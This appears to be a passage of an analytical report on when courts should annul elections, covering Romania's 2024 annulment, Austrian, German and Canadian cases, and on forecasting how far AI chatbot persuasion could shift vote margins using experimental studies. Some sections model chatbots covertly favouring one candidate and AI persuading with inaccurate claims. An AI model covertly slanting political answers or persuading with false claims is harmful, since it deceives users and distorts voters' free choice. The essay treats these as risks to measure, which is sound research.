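The criminal cases are unlikely to show whether the campaign changed the result, because none of the main charges depends on it. Prosecutors sent Georgescu to trial in September 2025 for complicity in an attempted coup. They allege that Horațiu Potra, a mercenary leader, sent men towards Bucharest after the court cancelled the election. Georgescu admits visiting a farm where his team met Potra but denies any part in a plot (Romania Insider, *Former presidential candidate Călin Georgescu sent to trial for complicity*). In March 2026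 a judge excluded witness testimony from the case (Ernst, *Bucharest Court invalidates witness testimonies in coup attempt case against Călin Georgescu*). The High Court nevertheless cleared the way for the trial of Georgescu, Potra and 20 others on 6 August (Dumitrescu, 2026, *Romania’s High Court clears trial of far-right ex-candidate Georgescu*).

On 11 November the judges postponed the main arguments until 2 December. The next day prosecutors charged Georgescu in a separate case involving a businessman who had paid €1.1 million for a supposed bank guarantee, according to Veridica's *Călin Georgescu, trimis în judecată în dosarul de înșelăciune*. He has been in custody in that case since 29 September.

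Opponents of the annulment want the authorities to investigate the ruling. Prosecutors opened a criminal file in July 2026 after receiving 600 complaints about the ruling (Marin, 2026, *Parchetul General confirmă că a deschis un dosar penal*). In November AUR, now in opposition, presented a 432-page report on the annulment, and Dan disputed its claims the next morning (Coșlea, 2026, *Replica lui Nicușor Dan la raportul AUR privind anularea alegerilor prezidențiale*).

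The European Commission opened a case in December 2024 over whether TikTok had met its duty to guard against the risk of election interference under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission was still collecting evidence in October 2026. A Commission spokesman said that its aim was not to settle who should have won, DailyBusiness.ro reported. TikTok could therefore be liable, and fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, even if the campaign had changed no votes. The Commission has preliminarily found TikTok in breach over a different matter, the "rabbit hole" effect of its recommendations (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*).

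### How sure a court has to be

Election courts seldom require proof that an irregularity changed who won. The main European guideline, the Code of Good Practice in Electoral Matters, calls for the power to annul an election where irregularities "may have affected the outcome". States differ on how much must be shown to meet that standard.

Austria's Constitutional Court requires very little evidence that an irregularity changed the result before it annuls an election. In the presidential run-off of May 2016, Alexander Van der Bellen beat Norbert Hofer by 30,863 votes. The court found that officials had broken the rules for counting postal votes, affecting about 78,000 ballots. It also found that the authorities had passed early results to the media, and that these had spread on social networks before the last polling stations closed. Christoph Grabenwarter, the court's president, recalled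 in a lecture to judges in Strasbourg that the court could not rule out that the leak had influenced how people voted and so the outcome (Grabenwarter (2026), in *The integrity of the democratic process and judicial control*). That possibility was enough for the court to annul the run-off, although nobody had produced evidence of deliberate fraud.

The miscounted ballots alone could have changed the winner only if officials had moved about 15,400 votes, or one in five of the ballots affected, from Hofer to Van der Bellen. The statisticians Erich Neuwirth and Walter Schachermayer compared these ballots with the pattern of results elsewhere and put the probability of a reversal far below one in a million. Their calculation covers only the counting. Van der Bellen won the repeat election that December.

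Germany's Federal Constitutional Court requires slightly more, a "concrete and not entirely remote possibility" that the error affected who won seats. It also annuls as little as it can, and annuls a whole election only if letting the result stand would be intolerable. On the Venice Commission's reading, some states, including Norway and Romania, ask whether an effect is more likely than not.

The commission recommends a high threshold, with annulment only where irregularities raise "genuine and objective doubts" about the result. But it considers proof of an actual effect "too high a hurdle". It does not give a number for the level of doubt required.

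The table compares these tests by the probability of causation each would require, which here means the chance that the result would have been different without the irregularity. Courts do not use such figures, so the table is only an interpretation of their tests. The last column applies the tests to the forged letter, for which even a perfect experiment gave a probability of causation anywhere from 18% to 100%.

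| Test | Probability required | Austria's counting errors (below one in a million) | The forged letter (18% to 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An influence is possible (Austria) | Above zero | Annul | Annul |
| A concrete, not entirely remote possibility (Germany) | Above some small figure | Uphold | Annul |
| Genuine and objective doubts (Venice Commission) | Substantial, but unstated | Uphold | Arguable |
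| More likely than not (Norway, Romania) | Above 50% | Uphold | Depends on the burden of proof |
| Proof of an effect | Close to 100% | Uphold | Uphold |

The burden of proof matters in the fourth row because the range runs from 18% to 100%, which includes values on both sides of 50%. A loser who had to show that the letter probably changed the result would fail because the probability could be as low as 18%, and a winner who had to show that it probably did not would fail because the probability could be as high as 100%. The burden normally lies with whoever brings the complaint. According to the Venice Commission, a court that acts on its own initiative, as Romania's did, has to explain what evidence convinced it that the irregularities may have had an impact.

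Two courts that both require an effect to be "more likely than not" can still apply very different tests, depending on what the irregularity must have affected. Under a provision of Norway's 2023 Election Act, the test is whether unlawful circumstances probably influenced how votes were distributed among the parties' lists. A campaign that shifted 500 votes would meet that test without coming close to changing who won.

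The wording of a test is only a rough guide to how judges apply it. The commission lists Mexico among the states where a possible effect can be enough, but in one case Mexico's electoral tribunal required violations that were serious, widespread and fully demonstrated.

### Miscounted ballots and misled voters

The test of whether something could have changed the result is harder to meet for mishandled ballots than for online campaigns. If officials mishandle 5,000 ballots and the margin is 20,000, the error cannot have changed the winner, and the complaint fails. The Austrian complaint met the test because the number of affected ballots was larger than the margin. For an online campaign, the only limit is the size of its audience. Romania has roughly 9 million TikTok users, and Georgescu's lead over third place was 351,000 votes. Almost any popular online campaign in a reasonably close election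 would meet the test.

The Venice Commission recognises that the effect of campaign violations is much harder to establish than that of counting errors. It still wants judges to be able to annul elections over such violations in extreme cases, because campaign rules would otherwise be ineffective. False or misleading claims by candidates are mostly protected speech, and the commission finds it hard to see how they could justify an annulment. It treats hidden funding differently because that breaks a law, though a judge still has to decide whether the candidate broke the rules or simply did well online.

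The commission also requires annulment decisions to identify the violations and the evidence precisely. Judges may use classified intelligence as background but must not rely on it alone, because neither the candidates nor the public can check it. They may also weigh several small violations together. This avoids overdetermination, in which each of two releases looks harmless only because the other would have been enough to change the result.

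The commission declined to judge the Romanian ruling. Under the commission's standards, the court's reliance on campaign finance was easier to justify than reliance on false content would have been. The court's handling of evidence is harder to defend, because the declassified documents it had were the agencies' own conclusions, published two days before the ruling, and it had little time to test them.

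The court's reasoning is weakest on the result. As Grabenwarter summarises it, the court found that one candidate had benefited from aggressive promotion that broke electoral law and abused social media algorithms, and that this had distorted the free vote and the candidates' equality of opportunity. The court did not estimate how many votes were affected. Romania's law on presidential elections sets a causal test for annulment, based on whether fraud could have changed who won or which candidates reached the run-off. But that law covers cases brought by a competitor. The court relied instead on its general constitutional duty to oversee the election, so it did not have to decide whether Georgescu would have missed the run-off without the promotion.

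No other court has filled the gap. Georgescu complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which declared the case inadmissible in March 2025, according to JURIST's *ECHR refuses to overrule Romania court annulment of presidential election* (2025). The European Convention's right to free elections covers the choice of a legislature, and the court has not applied it to presidential elections. The court therefore did not endorse the annulment, though people sometimes take its decision that way.

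### Bradshaw and Others v. the United Kingdom

Four months later, the Strasbourg court did consider the effect of disinformation. Three British politicians, Ben Bradshaw, Caroline Lucas and Alyn Smith, complained that their government had failed to investigate Russian interference properly or to protect elections against it. They did not seek to overturn a result.

The British government said it had seen no evidence of "successful" interference. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee observed that the government did not appear to have looked for any. A lack of evidence means little if nobody looked for it. Another parliamentary committee objected that nobody could define "successful" in retrospect.

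In *Bradshaw and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2025), seven judges of the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously. They accepted that there was credible evidence of Russian interference, intense enough to be capable of impairing the very essence of the right to free elections. They also accepted that its impact on individual voters, and so on any outcome, was difficult to assess accurately. They still found no violation, because Britain's response of two parliamentary inquiries and three relevant laws passed between 2022 and 2023 was within the wide discretion that states have in this area.

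The judges drew on an earlier case about parties that had overspent on advertising. In that case, the court said it would be very difficult, if not impossible, to establish a causal link between the excess spending and the number of votes a party won. Romania's court faced a similar question about Georgescu's undeclared money.

Under this judgment, a government may have to act if there is a real risk that a hostile state's interference will deprive people of a free choice, even before the harm is certain. In the terms used for Ann's headache, whether that risk exists is a question about the effects of causes, which evidence from many elections can help to answer, while annulment requires an answer about the causes of one effect. The finding that Britain did not violate the Convention is therefore no evidence about whether Russia changed a British result. The court could not rule on the 2016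 referendum in any case, because voters were not choosing a legislature.

One of the seven, András Jakab, agreed with the outcome but wanted clearer standards. He argued that the less democratic the country behind the interference, the more strongly states should be free to respond. On that view, attributing the interference to a country matters legally, even though it makes no difference to how many votes a message changes.

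### Canada's separate answers for the country and its districts

Canada held a public inquiry into foreign interference in its 2019 and 2021 federal elections. The commissioner, Justice Marie-Josée Hogue, had no power to annul either election. In her first report, in May 2024, she concluded that interference had not changed which party formed the government in either year. She found that it might have changed the result in a small number of the 338 electoral districts, but she could not be certain.

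She could be more confident about the national result because of the margin in seats. In 2021 the Liberals won 160 and the Conservatives 119. Erin O'Toole, the Conservative leader in that election, thought interference had cost his party up to nine seats. Even if he was right and the Liberals had won all nine, they would still have led by 151 to 128 had those seats gone to the Conservatives.

Races in individual districts were closer. In Steveston–Richmond East, near Vancouver, the Conservative Kenny Chiu lost by about 3,500 votes after false stories about him had circulated in Chinese-language media. If about 1,750 voters had switched from him to the winner, that would account for the margin. Hogue thought there was a reasonable possibility that the stories had affected the result. That finding would probably meet the German test, but not a more-likely-than-not standard.

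A simple calculation illustrates why her two conclusions are consistent. Suppose interference had an independent 10% chance of changing the result in each of ten districts. The chance that it changed at least one result is 65%. The chance that it made the Liberals the largest party is zero, because the Conservatives would have had to take 21 seats from the Liberals to overtake them. A court that heard the ten cases separately, and asked in each whether interference more likely than not changed the result, would uphold all ten results and would probably be wrong about at least one.

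Hogue also looked at how the Liberals chose their 2019 candidate in Don Valley North, a Toronto district. The seat was so safe for the party that interference in the selection would probably not have changed which party won. It could still have changed who sat in Parliament, and with far fewer votes than it would take to change the result of a general election.

### Should a possible effect be enough?

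The best argument for annulling an election on possibility alone is that stronger evidence will often never exist. Covert operators hide what they do, platforms hold the exposure data, and the new president takes office within weeks. If courts required proof that violations changed the result, a candidate could break every campaign finance rule and keep the office. Rules about who may open ballot envelopes exist because tampering leaves no trace, so when officials ignore them, a lack of evidence of fraud doesn't show that there was none. A strict rule also gives officials a reason to follow the procedure next time, even if the breach did no harm.

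But something improper that could have affected the result happens in almost every close election, so if that were enough for annulment, the losers would almost always have grounds to challenge. Annulment means that judges overrule the voters, and the Venice Commission warns that cancelling elections over minor misconduct could breed mistrust and reduce turnout. With a low threshold, a foreign service could also try to remove a front-runner by openly flooding TikTok with support for that candidate and waiting for the court to act. And a new vote does not restore the result the first would have had without the interference.

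The choice of threshold depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the irregularity changed the result, *A* the harm of letting a false result stand and *B* the harm of annulling a genuine one. Annulling does less expected harm if *p* × *A* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *B*, that is, if

*p* > *B*/(*A* + *B*)

If annulling a genuine result is as bad as accepting a false one, annulment is justified when the probability that the result is false exceeds 50%. If annulling a genuine result is half as bad, the threshold is 33%. Annulling at a probability of 1% makes sense only if accepting a false result is at least 99 times as bad as annulling a genuine one. The commission's principle that annulment must do less harm than accepting a flawed result supports this kind of weighing. The formula omits deterrence, which would lower the threshold, and the attacker's incentive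 to provoke an annulment, which would raise it.

Asking only whether the result could have changed therefore seems defensible for mishandled ballots, because the margin rules out most complaints and strict rules prevent fraud. That test is too weak for online persuasion, since almost any complaint would pass it. For campaigns, "more likely than not" is closer to a sensible standard, provided that judges can draw conclusions from a candidate's refusal to explain where the campaign's money came from.

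Romania's annulment was plainly justified under the possibility test. It might also have been justified under the stricter test, because the campaign would have changed the outcome if it won Georgescu about a sixth of his votes, or fewer. But the court did not make that case, and the public evidence is too thin to make it now. Romania could have avoided much of the problem by pursuing the undeclared spending, which is an offence whether or not it works, while Georgescu was still at 5% in the polls. Enforcing the law then would not have meant discarding more than 9 million votes.

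## Forecasting the electoral effect of AI persuasion

Forecasting how far AI could move the next election means estimating the effects of a cause, whereas judges in an election case ask what caused a result that already exists. Experiments can answer part of the forecasting question. Researchers randomly assign people either to talk to a chatbot that argues for a position or to talk about something else, then compare the two groups' opinions. A forecast must also account for how many voters would have such a conversation outside an experiment, and how much of its effect would last until they voted.

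### Experiments on conversations with AI

Two large studies published in 2025 showed that chatbots can change political opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025) tested 19 AI models on British political issues. More than 42,000 people took part, and their opinions moved an average of about 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100, according to Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*. A month after people talked to one of the models, GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

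In the other study, published in *Nature*, a team led by Lin had people in the United States, Canada and Poland talk to a chatbot that supported a leading candidate in a national election. In the American trials, about six minutes of conversation moved support by nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. The team questioned participants again weeks later, but even a lasting change in ratings would not show how anyone voted.

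The same average rise in a candidate's rating can change different numbers of votes. If everyone's rating of her on a 0-to-100 scale rises by 4 points, a person who rated her 10 now rates her 14 and still votes for her opponent. If 96 people in 100 don't move and the other four go from 0 to 100, the average also rises by 4 points, but four votes change.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared how well AI and skilled humans persuade people. They ran 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. In the experiments on opinion, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes.

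| Persuader | Average change in opinion, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 to 14 |

The AI's advantage came mainly from the amount it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When limited to human speed and length, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. Across all the persuaders, those who made more factual claims changed more opinions, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. An operation would therefore gain little persuasiveness by telling the truth, at least until someone corrected its false claims.

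Hackenburg and colleagues also measured behaviour by giving people a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. Giving away a few pence from a bonus is also a much smaller decision than changing one's vote. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by several of the same researchers, found that the effects of AI on attitudes and on behaviour can be unrelated.

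In all these experiments the chatbot openly argued for something. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert persuasion. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups and gave each group a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation. The covert persuasion moved opinion on the policy by 1 percentage point, and the open conversation moved it by 21.

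None of these studies measured votes. Their results are best read as evidence about one step in a longer calculation.

### From conversations to the margin

Let *r* be the share of voters an AI campaign reaches, *s* the net share of those voters who switch to its candidate, and *k* the share of that effect left on election day. As in the break-even calculation, each switched vote moves the margin by two, so

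change in the margin = 2 × *r* × *s* × *k*

Suppose Jones's campaign reaches 10% of voters, 3% of them switch from Smith to Jones, and a third of the effect lasts until election day. The margin moves by 2 × 0.10 × 0.03 × 1/3 = 0.002, or 0.2 points. In an election with 10 million voters, the campaign reaches a million people, 30,000 switch, and 10,000 of those still vote for Jones, which adds 20,000 votes to the margin. This shift is slightly smaller than Trump's 0.22-point margin in Michigan in 2016 and far smaller than the margin in most elections.

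The 3% is a guess, informed by the American result for candidates. The table changes one input at a time and keeps the other two at their original values.

| Input | Low value | Change in the margin | High value | Change in the margin | High value ÷ low value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share reached (originally 10%) | 0.3% | 0.006 points | 50% | 1.0 points | 167 |
| Net share switching (originally 3%) | 1% | 0.07 points | 21% | 1.4 points | 21 |
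| Share left on election day (originally a third) | 14% | 0.08 points | 100% | 0.6 points | 7 |

The forecast multiplies its inputs, so doubling any one of them doubles the result. Reach affects the forecast most because it is by far the most uncertain input. Its low value is roughly the share of voters who had a long conversation with one campaign's chatbot in 2026, and its high value is the share of American adults who use chatbots at all. Tappin argues more generally in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that research has concentrated on how persuasive a message is and neglected how many people see it.

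The values for switching come from the covert and open conversations in the eight-week experiment. The 21% is almost certainly too high for an election, because people can change their minds about an economic policy much more easily than about a candidate they have supported for months. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* also found that AI conversations made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but a voter can become a little less sure about Smith without switching to Jones.

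Persistence is the best measured of the three inputs. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later and found that the effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the effect had kept fading as quickly as it did in the first month after conversations with GPT-4o, almost none would have been left by then. The experiments used different models and questions, but together they suggest that the effect fades fast at first and then more slowly. A conversation held a month before the election would have nearly three times as much effect on election day as one held in January, and a conversation on the last day would have more effect than either.

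### What a persuaded voter costs

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates two steps that the political scientist John Zaller described in 1992. A voter first has to *receive* a message and can then *accept* or reject it. Most experiments on AI measure only acceptance, but campaigns also have to pay to reach voters.

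Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with videos to measure acceptance. In their first experiment, a conversation with a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants by about 13 points. About 5 points remained five weeks later. In a second experiment, on three issues, chatbots were no more persuasive than real 30- to 60-second campaign advertisements.

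For the first step, they bought advertisements from Meta, Facebook's parent company, inviting people to talk to a political chatbot. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations, or $3.68 each once they added the cost of running the AI. If each conversation has a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, one person in 20 changes their mind, so persuading one voter costs 20 × $3.68, or about $74. They made the same calculation for other ways of reaching people.

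| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter | Persuaded voters within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, through the paid survey site Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 | 5,500 |
| Chatbot, through Meta advertisements offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 | 57,000 |
| Chatbot, through Meta advertisements without payment | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 | No estimate |
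| Video advertisement on YouTube | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 | 21,000 |

The comparison between $48–$74 for AI and $100 for traditional methods, which commentators such as Simon often repeat, depends almost entirely on how much of an effect measured in a survey is assumed to survive in the real world, where people talk over an advertisement or look at their phones. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts to estimate this share. The median answer was 14%, with a range from 1% to 60%. They assumed that only 1% of the effect would survive for the YouTube advertisement, but applied no discount to the chatbot. They acknowledge this imbalance and warn that it could make chatbots look better than they are.

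With the median discount of 14%, a YouTube advertisement has a lasting effect of 0.7 points and costs about $7 per persuaded voter. If the same discount applies to chatbots, they cost about $340 to $530 per persuaded voter. Their discount may be smaller, because a person who chooses to talk to a chatbot is probably paying more attention than someone waiting for an advertisement to end. Still, AI is probably the more expensive way to win votes if the experts' median estimate is right, and the experiment does not show that it is cheaper.

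A "persuaded voter" here means someone who supports a tuition policy five weeks later and would not have done so otherwise. Changing that person's vote would presumably be harder.

The number of people willing to talk to a chatbot would limit a campaign more than cost would. At $74 each, the 38,875 switches that would have made Clinton president in 2016 come to about $2.9 million, a small fraction of the $500 million that campaigns and their supporters spent on advertising in Texas in 2026. But of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisements that offered payment, only 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the advertisement to half of all American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and persuade 57,000 people. Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin have roughly a tenth of the population, so about 5,700 of those people would live there, far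 fewer than the 38,875 needed.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found that they now outperform standard campaign advertisements. Better arguments change the forecast for acceptance, but they don't make more people reply to the model.

### Voters who can ignore the chatbot

In experiments, researchers pay participants to read what the AI writes, and people who sign up for surveys may be unusually willing to listen, whereas voters can delete the message. Several campaigns used AI to hold text conversations with voters in the 2026 midterm elections. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites one campaign in which 1.7% of targeted voters replied. Between 10% and 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more.

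If a campaign texts every voter and gets that response, *r* is 1.7%. With the original values for switching and persistence, the margin moves by 0.03 points, or about 3,400 votes in an election with 10 million voters. This may be an overestimate, because many of the people most likely to reply to a campaign's texts already support its candidate.

Voters may also react badly to attempts to persuade them. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) found that people in both Britain and the United States considered outreach less acceptable when its purpose was persuasion, and felt that it threatened their freedom. In Britain, they were also less willing to take part. The American result was in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

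A campaign could avoid the problem of replies by having AI write ordinary messages and posts. In the *Science* study, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a single message written by the same model, so the message alone had about 70% of the effect. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that neither conversation nor tailoring to the individual added much to the effect of one generic message. If a message can reach ten times as many voters as a conversation, it is the better choice. But participants in these experiments had to read the message, and a post that people scroll past might have almost no effect.

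Tadepalli goes further, arguing that AI persuasion has had no visible effect outside experiments. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the midterms, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of it. Tadepalli reasons that if the advertisements had worked, Republicans should have beaten their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

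This is good evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a small one. A four-point polling error could easily hide a gain of 0.2 points, or even 1 point, for the Republicans from the advertisements. Some of the effect could also have appeared in the polls before election day, and so would not have shown up as a polling error. An AI-generated video is still an advertisement, so its failure is weak evidence about the effect of conversations.

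### Opponents with the same tools

The formula so far covers only the case where one side uses AI. If Jones reaches 10% of voters and Smith reaches 8% with an equally persuasive chatbot, Jones gains 0.2 points and loses 0.16, for a net gain of 0.04. A new technology has its largest effect on who wins while only one side has it, and that period may be short. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, who is "personally pretty against AI" but used chatbots to text voters.

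In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans. The AI could raise belief in the theories as well as lower it, but later corrections reversed the increase. In an election, a correction would help only if it reached the same people before they voted. A false story released two days before the vote, like the recording in Slovakia, leaves little time for that.

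One side may have better AI tools than the other. Chen, Kalla and Le found that Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying AI could affect a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for. In the conspiracy experiments, one powerful model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote the theories. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that even a brief lesson gives voters some protection.

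A campaign's returns also diminish as it grows. The formula implies that reaching twice as many voters has twice the effect, but the people who answer first are probably the easiest to engage, and those who answer only after a fifth message may be less open to changing their minds. A voter who has already heard the case for Jones from advertisements, friends and two chatbots would learn little from a third chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open the possibility that repeated conversations instead reinforce each other.

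The forecast also has to compare the AI campaign with what would have happened without it. If Jones uses AI to replace professional canvassers, the relevant figure is how much more the AI persuades people than the canvassers do. In the British experiment, that difference was 5.9 points of opinion, compared with 13 points between the AI and no persuasion at all, so the effect on the margin would be less than half as large. If Jones uses AI to talk to people whom no canvasser would have contacted, the 13-point figure applies.

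### Chatbots that people already use

This assumes that a campaign has to persuade people to start a conversation, but many voters already talk to chatbots every day for their own reasons. About half of American adults use chatbots, and 42% of those users search for information with them, according to Pew Research Center figures cited in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). A company that controlled a popular chatbot, or someone who could manipulate its answers, would be able to reach these users without paying to recruit them.

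*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that political questions made up between 5% and 18% of the queries in two collections of chatbot conversations. Users mostly asked for facts, such as the date of the election, and much less often for advice on how to vote. Only 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election.

However, a conversation can change opinions even when nobody intends it to persuade. In the voice experiment in *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), people's views shifted even when the researchers had not instructed the AI to argue for anything. Chatbots also sometimes repeat false claims to users who ask about them, as with the accusation against Talarico. If many people hear the same slant or error, the effects add up instead of cancelling out, and a rival campaign may not know there is anything to answer.

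The eight-week experiment is the closest test of this possibility, since its chatbot waited for users to raise the subject. Velez and colleagues conclude from the small effect that survey experiments likely overstate the danger AI persuasion poses to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. That is a fair criticism of forecasts that combine the effect of an openly persuasive conversation with the reach of everyday use, because the methods that reach the most people seem to have the weakest effect on each of them.

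But a weak effect on half the electorate can still matter. Suppose that half of voters use chatbots, that every chatbot covertly favours Jones for the last eight weeks of the campaign, and that half of the users supported Smith at the start. If 1% of those Smith supporters switch to Jones, 0.25% of all voters change sides and the margin moves by 0.5 points. This estimate needs no deduction for fading, because the persuasion continues until election day. The effect is more than twice that of the original example, and would have been enough to reverse the 2016 result in Michigan but not in Pennsylvania or Wisconsin.

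This calculation probably overstates the risk from any one company. It applies a result about economic policy to a choice between candidates, and it assumes that every major chatbot favours the same side. A company with a fifth of the users would move the margin by 0.1 points. It would also run a considerable risk of being caught, since anyone can test a public chatbot by asking it the same political questions many times. But the calculation may understate the effect of using a chatbot for much longer than eight weeks. Someone who has relied on a chatbot for years might trust it more than the participants trusted theirs, and no experiment has run long enough to find out.

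Chatbots could also influence more voters openly. If the share of adults who asked them about the election rose from 8% to 40%, and many asked whom to vote for just before voting, reach would no longer be much of a limit and the effect would have no time to fade. If 3% of the adults who asked chatbots about the election switched candidates, the margin would move by 2.4 points. A shift of that size would decide many elections, but it would require the chatbots to mostly recommend the same candidate to people who had planned to vote for the other.

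### Simulated electorates

Some researchers try to avoid the limits of experiments by simulating the voters as well. In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) built an artificial social network in which AI models play both the public and the operation trying to influence it. In their main runs, 1,000 covert accounts targeted 10,000 simulated civilians. The operation had ten phases, from studying the population to adapting its messages, and an AI manager gave the accounts private instructions.

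Each civilian has a score from 0 to 10 for a belief, such as trust in public institutions. When a civilian encounters a post, an AI judge rates how relevant and persuasive the post is, which way it points and how confident the judge is in its rating. The program then changes the civilian's score by multiplying several numbers together:

change in belief = persuasiveness × trust in the source × personal weight × repetition × update rate × direction × confidence

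The researchers ran each simulation 13 times with the operation and 13 times without it, keeping the population and the rules the same. Trust in public institutions fell 0.34 points more with the operation than without it. In a separate set of runs, the operation raised trust in Russia and support for eating insects by 0.13 points each. All three results were statistically significant (p < 0.001).

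Those p-values show only that the simulation behaves consistently, not that real people would respond the same way. Running the simulation more times would make the p-values smaller without adding any evidence about people. The size of the effect also depends on settings the researchers chose. If they doubled the update rate, each post would change beliefs by twice as much, unless a score had reached the end of the scale. The simulation had one covert account for every ten civilians. In an electorate the size of Texas's, that would mean a million covert accounts, compared with the roughly 25,000 that Romanian intelligence described on TikTok.

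Olejnik and colleagues say that their results do not estimate real-world persuasion. They have not calibrated the judge's ratings against human ratings or the belief changes against experiments. The matched comparison provides the counterfactual by running the same election with and without the operation, but only for an electorate whose reactions the researchers have specified in advance.

Such a simulation can still show analysts what follows from their assumptions. In the runs about Russia and insects, beliefs on both subjects moved by the same amount, but the civilians posted about three times as much on Russia. If real populations behaved like that, the amount of conversation about a subject would be a poor measure of how far opinion had moved. A defender could also use the program to see which kinds of coordination a detection system misses, without knowing how many votes are at stake.

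A simulated electorate should reproduce results that its designers did not use to build it before anyone uses it to forecast votes. The eight-week experiment would be a demanding test, because a good simulation would have to predict that weeks of covert argument move opinion by about 1 point and one open conversation by about 21, and that most of a conversation's effect disappears within months. Past elections cannot provide the same test, because their counterfactual results are unknown. Campaigns could supply better evidence by randomly choosing which precincts receive their AI messages and comparing the official results, although ordinary differences between precincts would hide an effect as small as 0.03 points.

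## Evidence of societal harm when no single case can be proved

An effect of a fraction of a percentage point is usually too small to detect in one election, but small chances of changing the winner add up over many elections, as in the example of Canada's districts. Suppose AI disinformation has an independent 1% chance of changing the winner in each of 200 elections. On average it changes two results, and the chance that it changes at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. In any one election, though, the odds are 99 to 1 that the same candidate would have won without it.

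Checking the winning margins would narrow down which elections might have been changed. If the winner led by less than one point in eight of the 200 elections, and the two changed results are among those eight, each of the eight has a 25% chance of being one of them. That is still too low to say of any one election that AI disinformation probably decided it.

### Attributable risk

Epidemiologists have the same problem with diseases that have several causes. Suppose a factory leaks a chemical into a town's water, and 1,000 residents develop a certain cancer over the next 20 years, compared with the 800 expected from rates in similar towns. The leak caused about 200 of the cases, but doctors can't tell which patients would have stayed healthy without it.

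The excess as a share of all cases, here 20%, is called the attributable fraction. Its formula, 1 − *p*₀/*p*₁, is the same one that gives the lower bound on the probability of causation for the forged letter. If the leak prevented no cancers and nothing else distinguishes the patients, each patient's probability of causation is exactly 20%. A court that asks whether the leak more likely than not caused each illness would reject all 1,000 claims, including 200 from people the leak made ill. If there were 2,100 cases where 1,000 were expected, the fraction would be 52%, and the court would uphold every claim, including 1,000 from people who would have become ill anyway.

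The total can be proved in the cancer example because 200 extra cases are far more than chance would produce. Two extra defeats in 200 elections could easily be due to chance. If the targets of disinformation would otherwise have won about half of those elections, their number of wins would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 7. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-percentage-point difference in how often targets win, a researcher would need about 39,000 elections with AI disinformation and as many without it, and only local elections are that numerous.

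### Where the 1% comes from

Researchers can't count the changed results, so they have to calculate how many there were from estimates of the effect and the distribution of margins. The 1% in the example is invented, and a real figure would need evidence for both the effect and the margins.

Suppose again that 4% of elections have a margin below one point, and that the side AI helps is equally likely to win or lose a close race. If AI shifts the margin by 0.5 points, it changes the winner only where the side it helped won by less than 0.5 points, which is about 1% of elections. The table repeats the calculation for other shifts, three of which come from the earlier forecasts.

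| Shift in the margin | Where the figure comes from | Chance of changing the winner | Expected changes in 200 elections | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 points | A campaign texts every voter and 1.7% reply | 0.06% | 0.12 | 11% |
| 0.2 points | A campaign reaches 10% of voters | 0.4% | 0.8 | 55% |
| 0.5 points | All popular chatbots covertly favour one side | 1% | 2 | 87% |
| 1 point | Chosen for comparison | 2% | 4 | 98% |

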